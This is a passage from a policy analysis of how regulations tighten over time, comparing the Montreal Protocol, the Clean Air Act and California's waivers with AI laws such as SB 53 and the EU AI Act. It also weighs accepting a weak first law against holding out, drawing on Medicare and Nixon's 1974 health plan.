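| Delegated power | An agency, which can change a threshold or a list without a new law | The rule stays the same |
| Expiry date | Legislators, who have to pass a stricter version before or after the old one lapses | The provision disappears |

The last column matters because passing a law is hard. Suppose supporters and opponents of a stricter rule each have a 20% chance of getting a bill through. If the first law only requires a report, supporters must pass a bill to tighten the rule, so it tightens 20% of the time. If the first law contains a scheduled step, the rule tightens unless opponents pass a bill to stop it, so it tightens 80% of the time.

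An expiry date helps the side that doesn't need the provision. Opponents of a safety duty only have to wait for it to expire, but when a limit on regulators expires, the industry has to bargain for a new one. Cigarette companies had to do this in 1969, and AI developers would have had to under the June 2026 House draft, which would have barred state laws for three years.

Delegated power is the least binding of these mechanisms, because an agency may never use it unless the law also sets a deadline. It can also weaken regulation, as in the FRONTIER Act, under which the federal regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

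### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty designed to tighten over time is the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Developed countries agreed to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level in 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to half from mid-1998. The final cut would happen unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

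The treaty also required its members to reassess these limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They tightened the schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows a developed country's yearly consumption limit as a share of its 1986 level, excluding a few essential uses.

| Year | 1987 schedule | 1990 schedule | 1992 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
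| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

From 1995 to 2000, the original schedule would have allowed each country about four years' worth of CFCs at the 1986 rate, while the 1992 schedule allowed three months' worth.

Governments could move this quickly because of a procedure called adjustment. Under the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), members first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. No parliament has to ratify it. Any country may also adopt stricter measures than the treaty requires.

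Adjustment works only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. To add a chemical, members need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used both procedures at the London meeting. The new limits on CFCs, agreed on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment that added other chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride, took effect in August 1992, about 17 months after the CFC limits. The Copenhagen adjustments became binding on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

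An adjustment can be as simple as replacing a number. In 1995, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* tightened a limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a less harmful substitute for CFCs, by changing "three point one" to "two point eight". A rule without a number, such as a duty to publish a safety framework, is harder to tighten in this way.

### How far substitutes explain the phase-out

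A fast procedure would have achieved little if governments had not wanted to use it, and substitutes made them much more willing. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when strict regulation looked unlikely, and started again in 1986. Electronics companies found that they could clean circuit boards with other solvents or not clean them at all. By 1992 a complete phase-out looked far cheaper than it had five years earlier.

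The treaty deserves some credit for this, because a company had little reason to develop a more expensive chemical while CFCs remained cheap and legal. The 1987 cuts gave manufacturers reason to expect a market for substitutes. Climate researchers hope for this sequence, in which an early policy lowers the cost of a later one.

New scientific evidence also pushed governments towards a ban. In March 1988, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont responded within two weeks by announcing that it would stop making CFCs. The London meeting to review the treaty was still more than two years away.

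Methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows how the same treaty works when substitutes are poor. Members added it in 1992 and later agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2005. But American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate replacement, and in 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Some exemptions continued until 2016. Governments were therefore probably willing to phase out CFCs completely mostly because substitutes were available, while the adjustment procedure explains how soon their decisions became binding.

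### Reviews and triggers in the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to limit common air pollutants nationwide to levels that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In 1977 Congress also required the agency to review each limit every five years, with advice from independent scientists. A review can tighten a limit, loosen it or leave it unchanged.

The annual limit on fine particles, which get deep into the lungs, fell from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. But the EPA loosened its smog limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million in 1979, and in November 2025 it asked a federal court to throw out the 2024 limit on fine particles.

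The EPA often misses the five-year deadline. The Act lets citizens sue when it does, and these lawsuits have forced many of the reviews. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged for thirty years. After an environmental group and residents of a Missouri smelter town sued, a judge ordered the agency to complete a review, and in 2008 it cut the limit by 90%. The judge could only order the agency to make a decision, not to set a stricter limit, but by then the evidence against the old limit was overwhelming.

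The Act also contains an automatic trigger. The 1990 amendments sort areas with too much ozone into five classes, from marginal to extreme, and give most of them a deadline for meeting the limit. An area that misses its deadline generally moves up a class by law and faces stricter rules. In 2022 Denver moved from serious to severe, which lowered the threshold for the major-polluter rules from 50 tons of emissions a year to 25. This required no vote, but the EPA first had to determine that Denver had missed its deadline, and it can be late in making such determinations.

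### California's waiver

Federal law bars states from setting their own car emissions rules, but the EPA must grant California a waiver unless it finds a specific defect, for example that California does not need its own standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions. The default therefore favours the stricter rule. Since 1977, other states with air quality problems have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice.

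This arrangement lets one state tighten first and others follow without creating fifty different standards. California has received more than 100 waivers, and federal regulators have repeatedly adopted similar limits nationwide afterwards.

The EPA refused a waiver for California's greenhouse gas standards in 2008, then granted it in 2009. It withdrew part of another waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. A president can obstruct a waiver by appointing officials who read its conditions differently, but the next president can usually undo that.

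In 2025, Congress used a more lasting method to block California's schedule for cleaner cars. The schedule required 35% of new cars sold for the 2026 model year to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid vehicles, rising to 100% in 2035. About a dozen other jurisdictions had copied it. In December 2024, the EPA granted the waiver California needed to enforce the schedule. The following May, Congress passed resolutions cancelling this waiver and two others for trucks, and President Trump signed them in June.

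Congress acted under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent agency rule. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both advised that waivers were not rules covered by the act. California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions, arguing that Congress had misused the procedure.

The Congressional Review Act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law, so a future EPA may be unable to restore these waivers if the resolutions survive in court. The states that copied California lose their rules too, because they can enforce only standards for which California has a waiver, and this dependence on one federal permission made the stricter rules easy to stop.

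### What SB 53 asks for

SB 53 requires a review, but a weak one. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Department of Technology must advise legislators by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that only the legislature can adopt the changes. A court could probably order the department to deliver a late report but could not make legislators act on it.

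The three definitions decide which models and companies the law applies to. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident (the part of the law that failed in the OpenAI hack), the 15-day reporting deadline, or the $1 million maximum penalty. The department may comment on these but is not required to.

Newsom's administration proposed wider incident reporting in November 2026 through the governor's own order. This was the most serious attempt so far to strengthen SB 53, and it began outside the law's review clause, before the first report under that clause was due. The clause may still be useful for the computing threshold, a technical question that few politicians will raise unprompted.

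The department must also consider federal thresholds and align with them where that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress adopted a narrower definition of a frontier developer, the department could recommend in its yearly review that the law cover fewer companies.

A separate provision links California's incident reporting to federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to California's requirements. A developer can choose to follow the designated federal standard instead, but breaking it then violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable.

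If the federal government later tightened a designated standard, developers that had chosen it would face the stricter rule without a vote by California's legislature, but they could avoid it by withdrawing their choice and returning to California's 15-day deadline. If the federal standard became too weak, the office would have to revoke the designation. This arrangement protects California's minimum standard but does little to raise it.

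The $500 million revenue threshold is SB 53's only real automatic trigger. A developer that passes it takes on the heavier duties the next year, and the threshold does not rise with inflation. Those duties will therefore tend to apply to more companies as the industry grows, but they will not become stricter.

SB 53 bars local rules about catastrophic risk, and the bar has no expiry date or review. If the state's requirements become outdated, cities cannot add their own until legislators change the law.

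### Reviews and delegated powers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the European Commission to consider each year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. Broader reviews begin in 2028 and 2029, and the Commission must propose amendments if it finds them necessary. The reviews don't change the law by themselves, but the Commission has more power to act on its reviews than California's Department of Technology does.

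That power varies across the law. The Commission can add a high-risk use through a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within a set period, normally three months. The Commission can do this only within eight existing areas, such as employment and law enforcement, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already on the list. Adding a new area or a new ban requires legislation.

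The Commission can also change the computing threshold above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend it in light of technological change, which could mean lowering or raising it. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities are equivalent.

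These delegated powers last five years but renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The expiry date in the 1965 cigarette law had the opposite default.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the European Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for its first yearly review. The Commission published the review in May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026). Its staff had sorted 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 and examined about 30% of them in detail. They found one potential gap that needed further action: the law did not ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

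On most other subjects, the Commission and the member states that replied thought it was too early to judge. They wanted to see how the rules worked in practice, and the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect. One country suggested banning AI systems built to develop or distribute dangerous malware, but the Commission thought other laws probably covered this and decided to keep monitoring the risk.

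### The digital omnibus

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk uses on the Act's main list from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these requirements would have applied.

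The effects of the 16-month delay will last much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the new requirements. Under the original timetable, that tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale.

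The delay also appears to affect the mechanism for tightening the list. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives December 2027 as the start date for the Commission's power to add high-risk uses. Until then, the yearly reviews can't be based on experience with the high-risk rules, and that lack of experience was the main reason for the first review's caution.

The omnibus also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems intended to generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, as well as general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, detailed powers over the systems it supervises, including powers to inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover. But it loosened the duty on companies to ensure that their staff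 understand AI sufficiently, and they now only have to take measures that support staff learning.

The yearly review probably did not cause the new ban. Bertuzzi reported in March, two months before the Commission published its findings, that lawmakers and governments were already pushing for the ban in talks on the omnibus. The Commission's conclusion that existing bans did not cover these images may have helped settle the legal argument. The approaching deadline mattered more, because everyone who wanted a delay needed a new law by August, and that law could also include a ban.

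Frontier developers gained less from the omnibus than makers of high-risk systems did. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), the omnibus did not suspend or postpone the duties that already applied to general-purpose models.

### What tightens by default

| Provision | Who must act for the rule to tighten | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: yearly advice on definitions | Department of Technology, then the legislature and governor | The definitions stay the same |
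| SB 53: link to federal incident reporting | Federal government, the Office of Emergency Services and each developer | California's own deadline remains |
| SB 53: $500 million revenue threshold | Nobody | Growing developers take on heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315: audits from 2028 | Nobody | Audits begin |
| EU: yearly review of banned uses | Commission, Parliament and Council | The list stays the same |
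| EU: high-risk list and computing threshold | Commission, if Parliament and Council do not object | Both stay the same |
| EU: start dates for high-risk rules | Nobody | The requirements begin in 2027 and 2028 |

Most provisions that tighten by default bring in duties that legislators have already approved. Illinois's audit requirement and Europe's high-risk rules, for example, complete a first law without going beyond it. The Montreal Protocol went further, because its members used its adjustment procedure to replace a 50% cut with a ban. The nearest equivalents in AI law are the European Commission's delegated powers and the New York office's power to add transparency duties, and both depend on officials being willing to use them.

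Legislators can have good reasons to ask only for a report, since a test fixed years in advance may not suit later models. The European delay shows that a deadline can also arrive before the standards needed to meet it are ready. Even people who support the rule can then easily justify postponing it.

In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules on the main list start six months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date instead, which is simpler for companies but means the rules cannot start early even if the standards are ready early.

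California could use the same design for audits. A law could require them starting six months after the state had approved enough auditors, or in January 2029 at the latest. The law would need the final date because opponents could otherwise delay the audits indefinitely by slowing the approval of auditors.

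## Whether to accept a weak first law or hold out for a strong one

In August 2025, SB 53 still required independent audits of AI developers. Encode (2025), a sponsor of the bill, and other supporters urged the Assembly Appropriations Committee to pass it. In early September, Wiener removed the audits. On 24 September, Encode and its allies asked Newsom to sign the bill anyway.

They could have withdrawn their support and waited for a chance to pass something closer to SB 1047. Whether that would have been wiser depends on how much good the weak law does by itself and how it affects the likelihood of a strong one.

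### The case for accepting

The argument for accepting a weak law has four premises, each open to an objection.

1. *A strong law cannot pass now.* Newsom had vetoed one a year earlier. But what can pass depends partly on what supporters will settle for. Encode told CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. A governor who expects sponsors to accept a weaker bill has little reason to sign a stronger one.

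2. *The weak law does some good by itself.* Anthropic (2025) argued that without SB 53, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. But it also wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, so much of the benefit lies in preventing a decline that might not have happened.

3. *The weak law does not make a strong one much less likely.* Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, present SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence. On the day Newsom signed it, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act said it proved that safeguards were "both necessary and possible", according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025). Three months later, however, New York's governor used California's text to replace their stricter bill.

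4. *The weak law will not bring on a federal ceiling.* Congress came close to barring state AI laws before SB 53 became law, so refusing the bill would not have removed that danger. But SB 53 then gave Congress a set of mild duties to offer in exchange for preemption.

### The case for holding out

Holding out makes sense only if a better chance will come. An event like the OpenAI hack of July 2026 could provide one. Within four months of the hack, Newsom's administration was recommending independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. Someone who favoured holding out could argue that the hack would have led to these proposals even without an existing AI safety law in California. Someone who favoured accepting a weak law could reply that amending a law is faster than writing a new one, and that the alarm might have faded before a new one was written.

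People who hold out also expect pressure for action to last longer if legislators have no weak law to point to. This has some backing from experiments in which a weak policy reduced support for a strong one. But a campaign that keeps losing can run out of donors and volunteers, and its allies in the legislature may move to an issue they can win.

Holding out also works only if it can stop the weak bill. California's Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A single group that opposed the bill would probably have lost its influence over the text without stopping it. The three sponsoring groups together might have persuaded Wiener to withdraw the bill, but they could not have stopped another legislator from introducing something similar.

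Finally, holding out makes sense only if going years without a law does less harm than being stuck with a weak one. Encode's letter to Newsom said policymakers had failed to act on social media fifteen years earlier and children had been harmed as a result. That is a good argument against waiting, but it supports SB 53 only if a law this modest would protect people in the meantime.

### An example with made-up values

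Suppose that a strong law is worth 1, no law is worth 0, and a weak law is worth m. Holding out produces a strong law with probability p and otherwise nothing, so it is worth p. Accepting the weak law leads to a strong one with probability q. With probability r, Congress passes a law that cancels even the weak one. Otherwise the weak law stays as it is. Accepting is better when

q + (1 − q − r)m > p.

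These values are invented to illustrate the choice, and nobody has measured the real ones. If p is 0.20, m is 0.15 and r is 0, the condition becomes 0.15 + 0.85q > 0.20, so accepting the weak law is better if q is above about 0.06. The table keeps p at 0.20 and varies the other values.

| Weak law | Value of the weak law (m) | Chance of federal cancellation (r) | Accepting is better if q is above |
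|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, and safe from Congress | 0.15 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Modest, but at risk from Congress | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Almost empty, and safe from Congress | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |

In the top row, the weak law would be worth accepting even if it acted as a ceiling and cut the chance of a strong one from 20% to 7%, because its own benefits would make up for the loss. If the weak law were worth more than 0.20, it would be worth accepting even if it ruled out a strong law completely, provided that Congress left it alone. If the weak law were almost empty, almost all of the case for accepting it would depend on its leading to a better one.

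The table understates how much the risk of a federal ceiling matters, because a federal law that cancels the weak state law would usually block a stronger one too. Suppose q would be 0.15 if Congress did nothing. A 30% chance that Congress ends all state regulation lowers q to 0.105, just below the 0.11 needed. Supporters should then hold out, although they would have accepted the weak law without the federal threat.

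This reasoning leaves out the risk, shown by the 2025 moratorium, that Congress will ban state AI laws while supporters hold out for a strong one. Estimates of p should be lower to account for that risk. The example also gives a federal law no value, although the FRONTIER Act would be stricter than SB 53 in several ways.

The example also assumes that people who hold out and fail end up with nothing. If they have a 50% chance of getting the weak law later, holding out is worth 0.26 in the top row instead of 0.20, and accepting is better only if q is above about 0.13. Someone who thinks a strong law would do more harm than good would give it a negative value, and would have reason to oppose even the weak law if q is high.

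Timing is the most important omission. Suppose holding out has a 20% chance of producing a strong law after two years, while accepting can produce one only after six. If the greatest danger comes in years three to six, a strong law that follows acceptance arrives too late. Accepting then provides protection worth 0.15 in each of those years and holding out provides 0.20, so holding out is better however large q is. If the danger comes in the next two years, only the weak law can help. People who agree about the politics of AI regulation can therefore disagree about SB 53 if they expect dangerous models at different times.

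### What advocates, companies and critics have chosen

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said in an Encode press release that California should act because the federal government had not and the proposed moratorium had just failed. The bill's other supporters included the Service Employees International Union and the Little Hoover Commission, which oversees state government.

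Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted SB 53 in California but rejected it as a national model. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily return to the subject, while Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree that it should. In the example's terms, q is higher for the same text in California than in Congress.

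The group wanted a federal law to add outside verification, minimum standards, an agency able to update the rules, and emergency powers. In June 2026 it ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, offered most of what the group wanted in return for preemption. This is the best evidence from AI policy in favour of holding out. However, Congress has not passed the bill, and the hack may have done more than the moratorium's defeat to improve the offer.

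Some critics want a different kind of regulation. Stanford Law School's commentary *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that SB 53 is not enough. It compares AI with nuclear power, which governments regulate through inspections and continuous monitoring. The Future of Life Institute wants AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. For someone who wants such a ban, a law about publishing documents has a very low m.

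The legislators who wrote the state laws have also asked for more than those laws require. In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on AI companies to agree to slow down developing more powerful models until safety research caught up, with outsiders checking that they did. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, states that the agreement would not replace government action.

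Anthropic accepted SB 53 but named three things to improve: a computing threshold that might miss powerful models, too little detail about developers' tests, and regulators' inability to update the rules. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the bill could go further but worried that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have gone out of date. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and wanted a national policy instead, though it has since asked California to strengthen the law. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright.

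Some people who fear overregulation accept SB 53 because they hope regulation will go no further. The Reason Foundation considers it a better first step than SB 1047 and suggests other states align their definitions with it. When Illinois added an audit requirement, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for start-ups, said everything else in the Illinois law was "defensible" and close to SB 53. *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026) reports that he had expected Illinois to adopt California's standard and help make it a national one. Encode and Kudon can both accept SB 53 because they have opposite hopes for what follows it.

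### Medicare was supposed to grow

American campaigners for universal health insurance have faced the same choice several times. In 1946, President Truman opposed Senator Robert Taft's proposal for federal grants to help states subsidise private insurance for the poor, because he thought the grants would halt progress towards insurance for everyone, according to PBS's *November 19, 1945*. The Republicans won Congress that autumn, and Truman got neither the grants nor universal insurance.

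By 1952 his allies planned instead to start with hospital insurance for older people, who were poor, often ill and hard to insure privately. According to the Social Security Administration, only about one in eight had health insurance in 1950. Robert Ball, who ran Social Security when Medicare began, later called this plan a fallback position. "We expected Medicare to be a first step toward universal national health insurance," he wrote in a 1995 article quoted in *Background on Medicare’s founding and ease of expanding Medicare to all Americans* (Hartmann, 2010). Ball thought children might come next.

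Opponents of Medicare tried to stop it with a weaker law, but failed. In 1960 Congress passed the Kerr–Mills Act, which helped states pay for the care of older people with low incomes. In Miller Center's *Interview with Max Fine* (2008), Fine, who worked on Medicare under President Kennedy, says the act's sponsors meant to stop the Medicare campaign "in its tracks". Congress passed Medicare in 1965, and in the same law expanded Kerr–Mills into Medicaid, a much larger programme that also covers poor people of other ages.

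Medicare itself hardly expanded beyond older people. Marmor and Sullivan (2015), in *Medicare at 50*, count only two extensions to new groups, both in the 1970s: disabled people and patients with kidney failure. Part of the reason was that Medicare let hospitals and doctors largely set their own prices, a concession that helped the programme start smoothly. Hospitals' daily charges rose by an average of 14% a year from 1965 to 1971, and Medicare's spending more than doubled in its first five years. By 1970 politicians in both parties were more worried about the cost of health care than about extending it.

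Marmor and Sullivan put more weight on two ideas that became popular after Medicare passed. One was managed care, in which insurers supervise doctors' decisions and make doctors bear some of the financial risk. The other was competition between private insurers. Many people who might otherwise have campaigned to extend Medicare came to support managed care. The demand for universal insurance continued, so Medicare had not simply satisfied it, but reformers began to look for another way to insure everyone.

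Canada also expanded health insurance in stages. It began with programmes for the poor, then covered hospital care, and later doctors' services, for the whole population. US Medicare gave one age group fairly complete coverage, so that group had little to gain from extending it to others. This difference may help explain why the Canadian sequence reached everyone, though the two countries' political systems also differ.

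### The plan Kennedy refused

On 6 February 1974, President Nixon asked Congress to pass a Comprehensive Health Insurance Plan (*Nixon's Plan For Health Reform, In His Own Words*, 1974). Employers would have to offer private insurance and pay most of the premium, and the government would help people who were poor or out of work. Senator Edward Kennedy and the main unions wanted a single public insurer for everyone. According to Bird's *The Outlier*, both Nixon and his successor, Gerald Ford, promised to veto a bill to create one.

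Kennedy did negotiate. He and Wilbur Mills, the chairman of the House committee responsible for health insurance, introduced a compromise and held secret talks with the administration in a church near the Capitol. In the transcript in Kane's *Conversation* (2012), Stuart Altman, who took part for Nixon, told the PBS NewsHour that the negotiators thought they had agreed, but that the deal fell apart once wider politics came into it. Brandeis University's *Senior Statesman of Health Care* says the negotiators could not agree on the terms of a requirement to buy private insurance.

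The unions' campaign group, which Fine ran, opposed both Nixon's plan and Kennedy's compromise. It expected private insurers to keep the healthiest customers and leave the sickest to the government. In August 1974 Ford invited the group to the White House and asked it to support Nixon's plan, but nobody agreed. Some members hoped the November elections would produce a Congress able to override a veto, a hope Fine later called "a lot of wishful thinking". The Democrats won just over two-thirds of the House but less than that in the Senate, and no health insurance law followed.

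Medicare may have encouraged the unions and their allies to hold out. According to an article republished by the Nixon Foundation, Medicare was then only nine years old, and liberals hoped the next Democratic president would build on it. If Medicare did encourage them, the success of a first law led its supporters to overestimate the chance of a strong second one.

The next Democratic president, Jimmy Carter, preferred to expand insurance in phases. Kennedy refused again. He told the Edward M. Kennedy Oral History Project that Congress would have had to hold a new vote on each step, which meant "not just one battle, but a series of battles". This is a serious objection to gradual reform, though a law that scheduled the later steps would have partly answered it. But Kennedy's alternative was no more realistic. David Blumenthal, a former aide, said in a 2007 Miller Center interview that what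 Kennedy and the unions wanted was never going to pass. Columbia Journalism Review's *When Kennedy Didn’t Compromise* (2009) also attributes the failure of reform to the economy, health lobbyists and Carter's political weakness.

Congress did not pass a broad health insurance law until 2010, 36 years after Nixon's proposal. That law, the Affordable Care Act, relied heavily on private insurance, and Altman regards Nixon's plan as its model. Kennedy later called the 1974 failure a missed opportunity, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy Worked on Many Health Bills* (2009). In Mother Jones' *Kennedy and Health Care Then and Now* (2009), the historian Alvin Felzenberg said that Kennedy had given in to union pressure to wait and considered the failure his biggest regret.

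Senator Edward Kennedy's regret over rejecting Nixon's health plan does not prove that accepting it would have worked. Nixon was close to resigning, and Russell Long, who chaired the Senate committee that handled health insurance, wanted a much narrower bill. Nixon's plan might also have entrenched private insurers and made a single public insurer even less likely.

Still, the refusal looks like a mistake if the plan had a reasonable chance of passing, because the plan was worth a great deal. If it was worth 60% of what Kennedy wanted (another made-up value) and would have stayed in place, holding out was right only if the chance of getting a single public insurer was above 60%. Medicare was also worth accepting for what it did by itself, since it covered 54 million people by 2014 even though its designers were wrong about how it would grow.

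SB 53 does much less by itself than either of these health plans would, so the case for accepting it depends more on whether California later passes something stronger.
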